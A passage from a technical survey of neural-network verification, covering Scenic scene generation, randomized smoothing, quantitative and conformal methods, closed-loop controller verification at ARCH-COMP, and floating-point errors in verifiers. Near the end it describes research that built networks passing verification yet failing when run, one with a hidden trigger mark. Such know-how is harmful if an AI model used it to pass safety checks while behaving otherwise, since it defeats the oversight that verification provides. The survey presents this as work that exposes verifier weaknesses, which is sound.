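| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Cars close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Cars close to the camera, at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

Training on copies of the failed image made the network worse, probably because it overfitted to them. The broader scenario worked better than the narrower one, perhaps because the narrower one also caused overfitting. Precision in the overlap experiment varied by several points between runs, so the smaller differences here may be noise.

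In both projects, the training and test images came from the same kind of simulator, so the results do not show how much simulated training data helps on real photographs. Engineers later used Scenic scenes to retrain a network that steers taxiing aircraft, which the aviation section covers.

### Language models and generated video

Writing a Scenic program takes some skill, and several groups now use language models to do it. *ScenicRules* (2026) turns one-paragraph descriptions of real collisions into Scenic programs by giving a model an overview of the language, its main syntax and a few worked examples. Most of the programs follow the syntax closely, but minor errors remain, especially in complicated spatial relations and behaviours. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares how well large and small models write Scenic code, and *Chat2Scenic* (2026) has the model look up reference material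 and work in several rounds.

Scenic's checks catch only some errors. If the model puts a car on the left when it was on the right in the report, every scene can still be legal, with no overlapping cars, so someone has to compare the scenes with the report.

Other generators produce a scene directly and check it afterwards. *CasaGPT* (2025), which arranges furniture in rooms, draws several layouts, measures how much the objects overlap, and rejects layouts above a threshold. It then trains further on the layouts that passed and repeats the process, so the generator learns to produce fewer rooms with overlapping furniture. In control improvisation terms, this enforces a hard constraint approximately but doesn't limit how often one layout may appear, so the generator could drift towards a few safe arrangements.

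Video models can make synthetic scenes look more like real footage. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) adapts NVIDIA's Cosmos video models to driving and reports that training on the generated videos improves lane detection, object detection and driving policies, especially in difficult conditions. Adding the videos to a large set of real recordings still helped, though less in some settings. A renderer draws each car exactly where the program puts it, but a video model may leave out or move a car, which makes its label wrong.

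*Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) questions how earlier work measured such gains, because the benefit of synthetic data became negligible when the network trained only on real data made twice as many passes through that data. The paper's method, Dream4Drive, edits driving videos to insert rare situations. Adding synthetic samples that made up less than 2% of the data improved detection and tracking over real data alone at each training length tested.

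## From 2019: guarantees from random sampling

The verifiers described so far analyze a network neuron by neuron, so they fail on large networks unless the allowed change to the input is very small. Sampling methods only run the network on random inputs, and each run takes the same short time however hard a proof would be. In 2019 researchers used sampling to give the first robustness guarantees for classifiers of full-size photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. These guarantees hold only with a stated probability, and the meaning of that probability differs between methods.

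### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g out of any existing classifier f. To label an image, g makes many copies of it, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much an attacker can alter the image without changing g's answer. They measured the alteration by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the values. With values scaled from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to change 1,000 values by 8 of their 255 brightness steps each.

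Let p be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the commonest label. If p is above 1/2, g's answer is the same for every change shorter than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a normally distributed number falls with probability p. For p = 0.84 the radius R is about σ, and for p = 0.977 it is about 2σ. A slightly larger radius is possible when the second commonest label is rare, because this formula treats all the other labels as a single rival.

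The proof works by finding the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those with the same p. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, with a share p of the noisy copies on the correct side. The boundary lies σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the image. If the attacker moves the image less than this, more than half of the noisy copies stay on the correct side, so the majority vote stays correct. The argument holds for f of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can follow from p alone.

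### The number of samples

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and note the commonest label.
2. Run f on 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit on p, which is below the true p with a probability of at least 99.9%.
4. If the limit is above 1/2, report the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

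If σ is 0.5 and 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. If all 100,000 agree, the limit is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ, or 1.9. That is the largest radius possible with 100,000 samples. Doubling it to 7.6σ would take about 500 trillion samples, all in agreement. Using only 10,000 samples still allows a radius of 3.2σ, which is why many later experiments use that number.

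Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on one GPU. They also had to train the network f on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images does badly on noisy copies. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided any training by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by removing noise, and passing the result to an existing classifier. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to do both jobs in one pass.

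The table shows the share of ImageNet test images that each method labelled correctly and certified at three distances. Lei and colleagues measured all the times on the same type of GPU.

| Method | Samples | Time per image | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 100,000 | 80 s | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 10,000 | – | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
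| The same method with a smaller classifier | 10,000 | 232 s | 61.0% | 41.4% | 21.2% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 | 6 s | 62.6% | 45.2% | 27.0% |
| Lei and colleagues, deeper network | 100,000 | 101 s | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The 2022 result is still the highest in the table at the two shorter distances, partly because its classifier had 305 million parameters and extra training images. With a classifier the size of Lei and colleagues' network, the diffusion method was slightly less accurate than theirs and took almost 40 times as long. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) still reported higher accuracy on ImageNet for diffusion methods than for its own method, which ran 9 to 12 times faster.

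A single noise level cannot suit every image. With 10,000 samples and σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius is 1.6, so no image can be certified at 2.0. More noise raises this limit but makes more images unrecognisable. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one smoothed classifier to choose the noise level for each image and a second to label the image. The guarantee holds up to the smaller of the two radii, and the two error rates add. On small photographs, this took 60% more time than ordinary smoothing and gave useful accuracy at both small and large radii. On ImageNet, the gain was less clear. A fixed σ of 0.5 certified more images at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and the adaptive method certified more only at 2.0, where the fixed one could certify none.

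### Using fewer samples

Users often need to know only whether a particular distance can be certified, not the largest possible radius. With σ = 0.5, certifying a distance of 0.5 requires p to be above 0.841, and 40 copies that all agree are enough to show this. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) therefore samples in stages and stops once the answer is clear, either way. Checking the data repeatedly raises the chance of error, so the limits at each stage have to be stricter. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses confidence sequences, which are limits that hold at every sample size at once. At a distance of 0.5, they needed 531 samples on average, against 1,976 for the staged method. At a distance of 2, they needed 2,130 against 4,623. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*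 (2025) gets larger radii from the same samples by using tighter limits on the rival labels.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) run the network only once per image. They treat it as linear near the image, calculate how noise would spread through its outputs, and sample from that approximation. This was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi 4. Lin and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds, but they compute their confidence limit from samples of the approximation, so the limit does not account for the difference between the approximation and the real network.

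### What smoothing leaves uncovered

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The original classifier f may be as easy to fool as before, so anyone who wants the protection has to run g. Labelling an image with g takes far fewer samples than certifying it. Cohen and colleagues labelled an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the program abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also make the program abstain more often, even within the certified radius, by moving an image to a point where the majority is barely above half.

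The 99.9% is the minimum probability, over the random draw of noise, that the program either abstains or reports a radius within which no change alters g's answer. Over 1,000 images, this allows up to one false certificate on average. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales up networks with deterministic guarantees, objects that this error rate is too high for security-critical uses and that lowering it takes many more samples. The second objection is weak. When all the samples agree, cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many samples for the same radius, though the rate never reaches zero.

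Smoothing works less well when the attacker may change every input value by up to ε, as in most of the tests in earlier sections. If all d values change by ε, the Euclidean distance is ε√d, so a radius of R covers only ε = R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, a radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to 2.3/255 per value. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the same radius covers only about 0.33/255, a third of one brightness step.

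This makes smoothing competitive with certified training on CIFAR-10 when the changes are small. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of test images at a radius of 0.5, with 91.2% clean accuracy. The best certified training certified about the same share at 2/255. Its clean accuracy was 12 points lower, but it used no extra images and its proofs are not probabilistic. Smoothing falls far behind at 8/255, which requires a radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of images at 1.75, compared with about 35% for certified training.

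Several theorems suggest that other kinds of noise will not help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a large class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, a rate Gaussian noise already achieves. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that noise able to certify a fixed ε for every f must grow with √d, until it obscures the image.

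One reply, from Cohen and colleagues, is that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224-by-224 image gives a 56-by-56 image with a quarter of the noise, so σ can be four times as large. The radius and √d then both grow fourfold, so the certified ε is unchanged. The argument fails when the extra pixels carry detail that the classifier needs.

Other replies look for cases the theorems don't cover. According to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), the barrier applies to methods that use no information about f except the probability p. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) reviews remedies including double sampling, which collects more information by sampling from a second noise distribution but takes more computation. Another remedy is to reduce the dimension of the data before smoothing, which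 can also save time.

### Counting the failures

Quantitative verification measures how often a network breaks a property. It works on the original network, whereas smoothing certifies a modified classifier. For example, the network f from the first section computes the larger of |x1| and |x2| for inputs between −1 and 1. Given the specification f ≤ 0.9, an ordinary verifier returns a counterexample such as (1, 0). The quantitative answer is 19%, because the failing inputs form a border around a square that covers 81% of the area.

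Exact counts are harder to compute than yes-or-no answers. The section on exact solvers described how to translate a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a network whose output reaches m/3 only at the true-or-false assignments that satisfy the formula. Counting those inputs counts the formula's solutions, so the problem is #P-hard. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) proved this even for binarized networks, whose weights and neurons take only two values.

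Binarized networks have the advantage that a program can rewrite them as logical formulas. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) describes NPAQ, a tool that does this and passes the formula to a model counter. NPAQ can estimate how many small changes to an image alter its label, or how often a network treats people differently because of a protected trait. An approximate model counter gives a number within a chosen factor of the true count, with a chosen probability of error. That probability comes from the counter's random choices, and the count still covers every possible input.

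For ordinary networks, *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proposes CountingProVe, which shrinks the problem until an exact counter can finish. It samples some failing inputs, cuts the region at the median value of one neuron, keeps one side at random, and repeats. Doubling the final count once per cut gives the right total on average. Repeating the whole procedure several times and applying a safety margin gives a lower limit on the failure rate that holds with high probability.

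### Sampling with error bars

Plain sampling takes less work than either kind of counting. The tester draws n inputs from a chosen distribution, runs the network and reports the share that fail. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within e of the true rate, with confidence 1 − δ, if

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2e²)

Estimating a probability to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence takes about 38,000 runs, whatever the size of the network. For f ≤ 0.9, these runs would give an estimate between 18% and 20%. If 100,000 random inputs all pass, the failure rate is below 0.007% with 99.9% confidence. The same calculation limited the smoothing radius to 3.8σ. Measuring much lower rates calls for importance sampling, as in the tests of whole vehicles.

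The result depends on the distribution the tester chose, and an attacker deliberately looks for failing inputs that random sampling would almost never draw.

### Conformal prediction in NNV

Conformal prediction uses past samples to compute a range that will probably contain the next one. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents it as a way to check networks that are too large for exact methods, with tighter bounds than fast verifiers give. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) shows that standard conformal prediction is a special case of scenario optimization, another way to get guarantees from random samples.

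An early version for networks, which *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes, simply put a box around the likely outputs. NNV, the Vanderbilt verifier, now uses a more precise shape. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, explain the steps:

1. Search at random for a counterexample.
2. If none turns up, train a simpler model, the surrogate, to imitate the network on the allowed inputs.
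3. Run both on new random inputs, called the calibration set, and record the surrogate's errors.
4. Widen the surrogate's set of possible outputs by one of the largest errors.
5. Check whether the widened set touches any forbidden output.

With at least 99.9% confidence over the draw of the calibration inputs, a new random input has at least a 99.9% probability of giving an output inside the set. Using the second-largest calibration error as the bound, this guarantee requires at least 9,230 calibration inputs. The bound is too small only if at most one of the 9,230 errors is among the worst 0.1% of all possible errors. On average about nine are, and the probability of one or none is just under 0.001.

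The set can miss some of the small network's outputs. Suppose the surrogate always predicts 0, so its error is f itself. The second-largest of 9,230 random values of f would typically be about 0.9999, and the method would report that f stays below that. This is true for more than 99.9% of the square but false at its edges, where f reaches 1.

Tumlin and colleagues tested the method on TinyYOLO, a network that finds objects in images. They picked three properties at random from a set of 72, and the method confirmed all three, taking 111 to 132 seconds for each. The time depends on how long the network takes to run, not on how many unstable neurons it has, although large outputs take more memory. Three properties are too few to show how often the method succeeds.

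In smoothing, the 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky draw of noise produces a wrong certificate, and a correct certificate protects against every change within the radius. In NNV's method, the guarantee can miss 0.1% of the allowed inputs even when the calibration set is not unlucky, and an attacker can search for those inputs. NNV's method therefore suits random disturbances such as sensor noise better than deliberate attacks.

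NNV's developers acknowledge in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the method gives "only probabilistic guarantees". The competition still gives a sampled answer the same score as a proof unless another tool finds a counterexample.

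## From 2019: controllers in a loop, and systems checked part by part

A network that steers a vehicle or robot runs many times a second, and each output affects the inputs it receives next. A proof about a single run therefore does not show that the vehicle or robot stays safe. A verifier for the closed loop, meaning the controller and the physical system it steers, has to track every state the system could reach at each step. Since 2019, developers of such verifiers have compared them each year at ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition. These verifiers can still handle only small systems, so other researchers split larger systems into parts and check each part separately.

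### How the overestimate grows

Suppose the state of a system is a single number x, such as a cart's distance from the point where it should stop. At each step a controller outputs u, and the state becomes x + u. The controller is the network

u = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x)

which always equals −x/2. Each step therefore halves the distance, and a cart that starts anywhere between −1 and 1 is within 0.001 of its target after ten steps.

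A verifier that keeps only intervals gets a very different result. If x lies between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so x + u seems to lie between −1.5 and 1.5. This range is too wide because u is 0.5 only when x is −1. Each step widens the range by half, so after ten steps the verifier allows any distance up to 58.

Linear bounds do better because they record how u depends on x. The triangle relaxation puts u within 0.25 of −x/2, so x + u is within 0.25 of x/2 and lies between −0.75 and 0.75. The range shrinks by a quarter at each step and reaches ±0.056 after ten. This is still 58 times as wide as the true range, but it shows that the cart settles.

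With several state variables, a verifier can lose precision even if it computes the tightest bounds at every step, a problem called wrapping error. Suppose a system turns a square of possible states by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide, and the verifier turns that whole box in the next step. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, but the verifier's box is 16 times as wide.

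A verifier can also treat the whole run as one long network. The cruise controller in ARCH-COMP has five layers of 20 neurons and acts 50 times in the five seconds under test, so the unrolled network has 250 layers and 5,000 neurons, with the car's equations of motion between copies of the controller. The slack in the verifier's bounds then grows with depth, as in any deep network.

An exact solver can in principle always settle the question if the controller uses ReLUs, the equations of motion are linear and the number of steps is fixed. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, as earlier sections noted for narrow networks and linear hybrid systems. Closed-loop verifiers therefore usually cover a fixed period and sometimes return "don't know".

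### Keeping dependencies and splitting the start

One remedy is to describe the set of states with a shape that keeps track of dependencies. A zonotope turns with the system, so the rotating square causes no wrapping error. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, whose symbols can also be multiplied together, so the shapes can curve. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops, and JuliaReach describe the motion with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus a small interval that bounds the error. For example, when x is between −0.5 and 0.5, a Taylor model of sin x is x − x³/6 plus an error interval of ±0.00026.

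Verifiers also split the set of initial states and follow each piece separately. In the cart example, one cut at zero makes linear bounds exact, because each half keeps the same ReLU active at every step. With intervals, every piece still grows 50% wider at each step, so it takes 1,154 pieces to keep each one narrower than 0.1 after ten steps. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables. Cutting each variable's range into ten gives 10,000 pieces for four variables and a trillion for twelve.

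### Certificates that cover every step at once

A certificate replaces the step-by-step calculation with a condition on a single step. One kind of certificate, a barrier function B, is at most 0 on every initial state and positive on every unsafe state. If no step can take the system from a state where B is at most 0 to one where B is positive, the system never becomes unsafe.

For the cart, let B(x) = |x| − 1. The linear bounds showed that a cart between −1 and 1 is between −0.75 and 0.75 one step later. This proves that the cart stays between −1 and 1 at every later step. The interval bound of ±1.5 is too loose to prove it.

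A Lyapunov function V proves that the system settles at its target. V is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. For the cart, V(x) = x² works because each step cuts it to a quarter. But near the target, the decrease of 0.75x² shrinks towards 0, so even slightly loose bounds make the proof fail. Engineers therefore usually leave out a small region around the target and prove only that the system reaches that region and stays there.

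For complicated systems, engineers can train a second network to serve as B or V. They then use a verifier to try to prove the one-step condition over the whole region of states, and add any counterexamples to the training data. The controller-stability benchmark mentioned in the section on branch and bound contains problems of this kind. But training may not find a certificate even when the system is safe.

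Large systems need further reductions in computation. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) studies chains of subsystems, such as a line of cars, in which a disturbance should not grow as it passes along. Its algorithm removes any part that matches one already verified, checks one representative of each group of equivalent parts, and drops verified parts that don't depend on the rest. A few checks can cover nearly all the cars in a long line of identical ones.

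### ARCH-COMP in 2025 and 2026

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 benchmarks and five tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach, NNV and immrax. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the same benchmarks and the same tools except NNV. The systems have 2 to 12 state variables. The controllers have at most five hidden layers and 1,000 neurons, far fewer than in the largest networks that verifiers can handle in isolation.

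The table shows how long three of the tools took in 2026 to prove some of the properties. All three ran on the same 64-core server.

| System | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 20 | No proof | 67 s | 825 s |
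| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof | No proof | No proof |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 500 | No proof | No proof | No proof |

Training the obstacle-avoiding robot's second controller on sets of states instead of single points made CORA's proof about 180 times as fast. CROWN-Reach needed to split the initial set into 25 pieces for this controller and 640 for the ordinary one.

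For the pole, CORA found a proof when it shrank each initial range to 40% of its length, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the overestimate builds up because the controller acts so often, every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor's property only when the initial ranges of six variables were cut to a hundredth of their length, which leaves a trillionth of the volume.

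Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking problem to its nonlinear specification, which sets a higher speed limit when the spacecraft is farther away. The margin is also small, since at the nearest corner of the initial set the speed limit is 0.403 and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396. JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of initial velocities. CORA's set of possible states grew out of control, although its simulated runs looked stable.

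The tools improved mostly in speed between the two years. The four returning tools settled essentially the same problems as in 2025, but JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

The answers also depend on how each tool models the system. In VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend, the pilot can respond with a range of accelerations, but some tools follow only one acceleration at each step. For an aircraft with an initial vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second, CORA proved safety when the pilot always chose the middle acceleration and found a violation when the pilot always chose the worst one. In the single pendulum benchmark, the controller normally holds its output constant between updates. immrax instead assumes continuous updates, which makes the property false.

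### Branch and bound over the whole loop

The September 2026 paper *Closing the Loop* applies branch and bound to the controller and the physical system together. Its method, CLIPPER, covers each nonlinear equation of motion with a grid and computes linear upper and lower bounds on every cell. Bound propagation can then pass through the equations the same way it passes through the layers of a network.

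CLIPPER first computes a box of possible states at every step. If a box is too wide to prove the property, CLIPPER computes tighter bounds as linear functions of the initial state, which keeps dependencies between steps. If those also fail, it splits a neuron or the range of a state variable, including state variables at intermediate steps. With the same number of splits, splitting intermediate states gave a final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial states.

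The paper uses 12 problems from the 2025 competition, converted from continuous time to discrete steps. CLIPPER handled ten, proving six of the eight true properties and computing the reachable states for the four false ones. CORA handled eight, immrax seven, and three other tools four each. On the unicycle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while two earlier solvers that used mixed-integer programs took 3,941 and 16,348. CORA took 13, probably because the unicycle's changing heading rotates the set of states, which causes wrapping error in CLIPPER's boxes. The quadrotor and docking problems stayed unsolved.

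This comparison probably understates what the competing tools can do. CROWN-Reach, which the CLIPPER team modified for discrete time, gave no answer for cruise control or the unicycle, but its developers used it to verify both in seconds at ARCH-COMP. CORA proved the quadrotor's property at the competition but not in this comparison.

Three properties that tools had proved at ARCH-COMP also became false after the conversion to discrete steps. Two of them concern a cart on a spring, which the conversion simulates in steps of half a second. Each step enlarges the spring's swing by about 12%, so after ten steps it is about three times as large as it should be. This probably explains why the cart misses its goal.

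### Contracts between parts

Contracts let engineers avoid analysing a whole system at once. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives the basic rule that a two-part system satisfies a property P if the first part satisfies P under some assumption A and the second part guarantees A.

In the cart example, P is the property that x stays between −1 and 1. A can be the property that, for every x in this range, the network's output lies between −1 − x and 1 − x. A verifier can check A on the network alone. Showing that A implies P takes one line, because adding x to the output gives a number between −1 and 1. If engineers retrain the controller, they only have to check A again.

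*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) builds on this idea. Engineers write the network's specification in a language called Vehicle, and software translates it into a training loss, a set of queries for the verifier Marabou, and a form that a theorem prover can use to reason about the rest of the system. The paper identifies only one earlier attempt to verify such systems this way. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) presents a related theory of how proofs about connected parts combine, but leaves practical tools to future work.

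The rule is easy to apply when the network's inputs are distances and speeds, but harder when they are camera images, because nobody can write a guarantee such as "report every car within 45 metres" as a condition on pixels.

### Deriving the camera's contract from the car's

Dreossi and colleagues started from the requirement on the whole car, using the imaginary perfect and always-wrong classifiers described in the section on simulation. A simplified calculation shows how much this narrows the problem. Suppose a car brakes at 5 metres per second squared and must stay 5 metres from a stationary car ahead. At speed v, it must start braking at least v²/10 + 5 metres away. Radar detects the other car at 30 metres, and the camera can detect it earlier.

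If the other car is 50 metres away, there are three ranges of speed:

- Below 15.8 metres per second, the radar alone is enough, so the camera's answer does not matter.
- Above 21.2 metres per second, the car breaks the requirement even with a perfect camera.
- Between these speeds, safety depends on the camera network.

In the middle range, the calculation also gives a deadline, without defining what a car looks like. At 20 metres per second, the network must report the car before the car is closer than 45 metres.

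Dreossi and colleagues searched this middle region for the network's mistakes. If no mistake makes the whole car break the requirement, their algorithm updates the region and searches again. It cannot prove the car safe, because it finds both the region and the mistakes by sampling. The check also depends on generating the images with a program, so that each car's position is known.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses a similar division for finite-state models. It groups the controller and the equations of motion into one part, which model checkers can analyse, and works out which assumptions about the camera and its network are needed to verify the system.

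A good contract for the network may not be enough if other software translates the network's output before the controller uses it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that this translation needs checking too. For example, if software labels everything beyond 40 metres as "far", a correct reading of 44 metres could still lead the car to brake too late.

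### Contracts that hold with a probability

A neural network that processes camera images will sometimes be wrong, so its contract may have to allow a small probability of failure. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points to sampling methods for image networks as one source of such probabilistic guarantees.

Probabilistic contracts are harder to combine than ordinary ones. Suppose the network gives an unacceptable answer on at most 0.1% of images, and a run of 50 steps is safe if every answer is acceptable. Adding the probabilities gives a bound of 5% on the share of runs that contain an unacceptable answer, which is too weak for a car.

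If the car crashes only after ten misses in a row, multiplying the miss probabilities gives 10⁻³⁰, which is valid only if the misses are independent. Successive images of the same scene are nearly identical, so a network that misses an orange car in one image will probably miss it in the next.

The 0.1% applies to images drawn from the same distribution as the test images, but in a closed loop the controller's actions influence which images come next. If a car drifts towards the edge of the road, its network may receive images that were rare in the tests.

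### Splitting a single network

Contracts can also be used to verify one large network in pieces. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, which cuts a network between layers and verifies the pieces in order. The range it proves for one piece's outputs becomes the assumption about the next piece's inputs.

The stacked network from the section on fast bounds shows how much checking part by part can help. Ten levels of the small network f contain 1,023 copies, and the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 77 on the output, whose true maximum is 1. Verifying each copy separately proves that its output lies between 0 and 1, and this range becomes the input range for the next level. The whole proof takes about 6,000 bounds.

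Cutting can also lose information. If the first piece outputs x and −x, their sum is always 0, but a verifier that passes on only their separate ranges, −1 to 1 each, allows a sum of up to 2. CoVeNN therefore tightens the ranges when the proof fails. In the paper's example, the first estimate puts two values within ±5 and ±10, while sampled inputs reach only ±2 and ±4. CoVeNN tries ±3 and ±5. The verifier cannot prove these ranges, but in the attempt it proves ±4 and ±7, which are tight enough for the next piece.

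The team tested seven networks, with 20 robustness properties each, on a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. The ResNets classify small photographs, and the VAEs reconstruct their input. The table shows how many properties NeuralSAT proved on its own and inside CoVeNN.

| Network | Layers | Neurons | NeuralSAT alone | With CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 20 | 283,000 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet | 38 | 627,000 | 0 | 9 |
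| ResNet | 56 | 700,000 | 0 | 18 |
| ResNet | 110 | 1,032,000 | 0 | 13 |
| VAE | 20 | 43,000 | 3 | 20 |
| Wider VAE | 20 | 86,000 | 0 | 19 |
| Deeper VAE | 28 | 44,000 | 0 | 5 |

In total, CoVeNN proved 95 properties, compared with 14 for NeuralSAT alone and 11 for α,β-CROWN alone. With α,β-CROWN inside it, CoVeNN proved 59. Without the tightening step, the NeuralSAT version proved 45.

Much of the gain comes from saving memory, because the verifiers often ran out of it when they checked a whole network. On the smallest ResNet, which fit in memory, CoVeNN proved no more properties than NeuralSAT did. A GPU with more memory would probably reduce CoVeNN's advantage on the other networks. No tool settled the remaining 42 properties, so some of them may be false.

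## From 2021: errors in verifiers, and proofs that can be checked

A verifier can report a false property as proved because its program may contain a bug or may analyze a slightly different network from the one that runs. Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over exact real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to a limited number of digits. Around 2021, two groups used this difference to build networks and inputs that passed verification but failed when run. Others have since tested verifiers for bugs and developed proofs that a separate program can check.

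### How rounding changes an answer

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so it can store 16,777,216 (2^24) and 16,777,218 but not 16,777,217. If a program adds 1 to 16,777,216, the result rounds back to 16,777,216, and subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0. If the program subtracts before adding the 1, it gets the correct answer, 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1.

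Every neuron computes a sum of this kind, and the order of the additions depends on the software and the hardware. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on a GPU and on an ordinary processor. In most networks the differences are tiny, but they can change the answer when a property holds by a very small margin or when someone has designed the network to exploit them.

### Verified networks that failed

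In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They took 32 handwritten digits and 32 small colour photographs that the verifier had proved robust. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, then used the verifier to find the allowed input closest to being mislabelled. They nudged that input by less than a millionth at a time until the real network mislabelled it.

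They repeated this for five standard ways of computing the network's layers and succeeded in 82 of the 320 combinations. Half of the 64 attempts succeeded against the method with the largest rounding errors, a shortcut designed for speed. Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so these rates do not show how often errors occur on ordinary images.

The fast verifier CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the dimmed ones. Its bounds are too loose to prove a property that holds by so little, which accidentally protected it from giving false proofs. But when Jia and Rinard designed the network as well as the input, CROWN gave a false proof too.

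Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, caused a much larger error. They built a network in which a neuron adds and subtracts very large numbers, as in the example above. The verifier's solver lost the small number and concluded that the network gave every input the same label, when it actually gave some inputs a different one. The verifier was wrong on all 8,500 versions of the network they tried, with each of three solvers. They also attached such a network to an ordinary digit classifier. The combined network passed verification just as the original did, but a chosen mark in the image could trigger different behaviour.

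This matters most to someone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier. A very small change to the weights defeated this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expected others to be possible.

Some verifiers, such as DeepZ, allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The bounds then contain the exact output, but they may not contain the output of the deployed network. Slides by the car-parts maker Continental (2026), from a project with the University of Szeged, give the example of adding 2^53, 1 and 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Just above 2^53, this format can store only even whole numbers. A verifier that adds the two 1s first gets exactly 2^53 + 2 for both bounds. A deployed network that adds the 1s to 2^53 one at a time loses both and outputs 2^53, which is outside the bounds.

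### Testing verifiers against known answers

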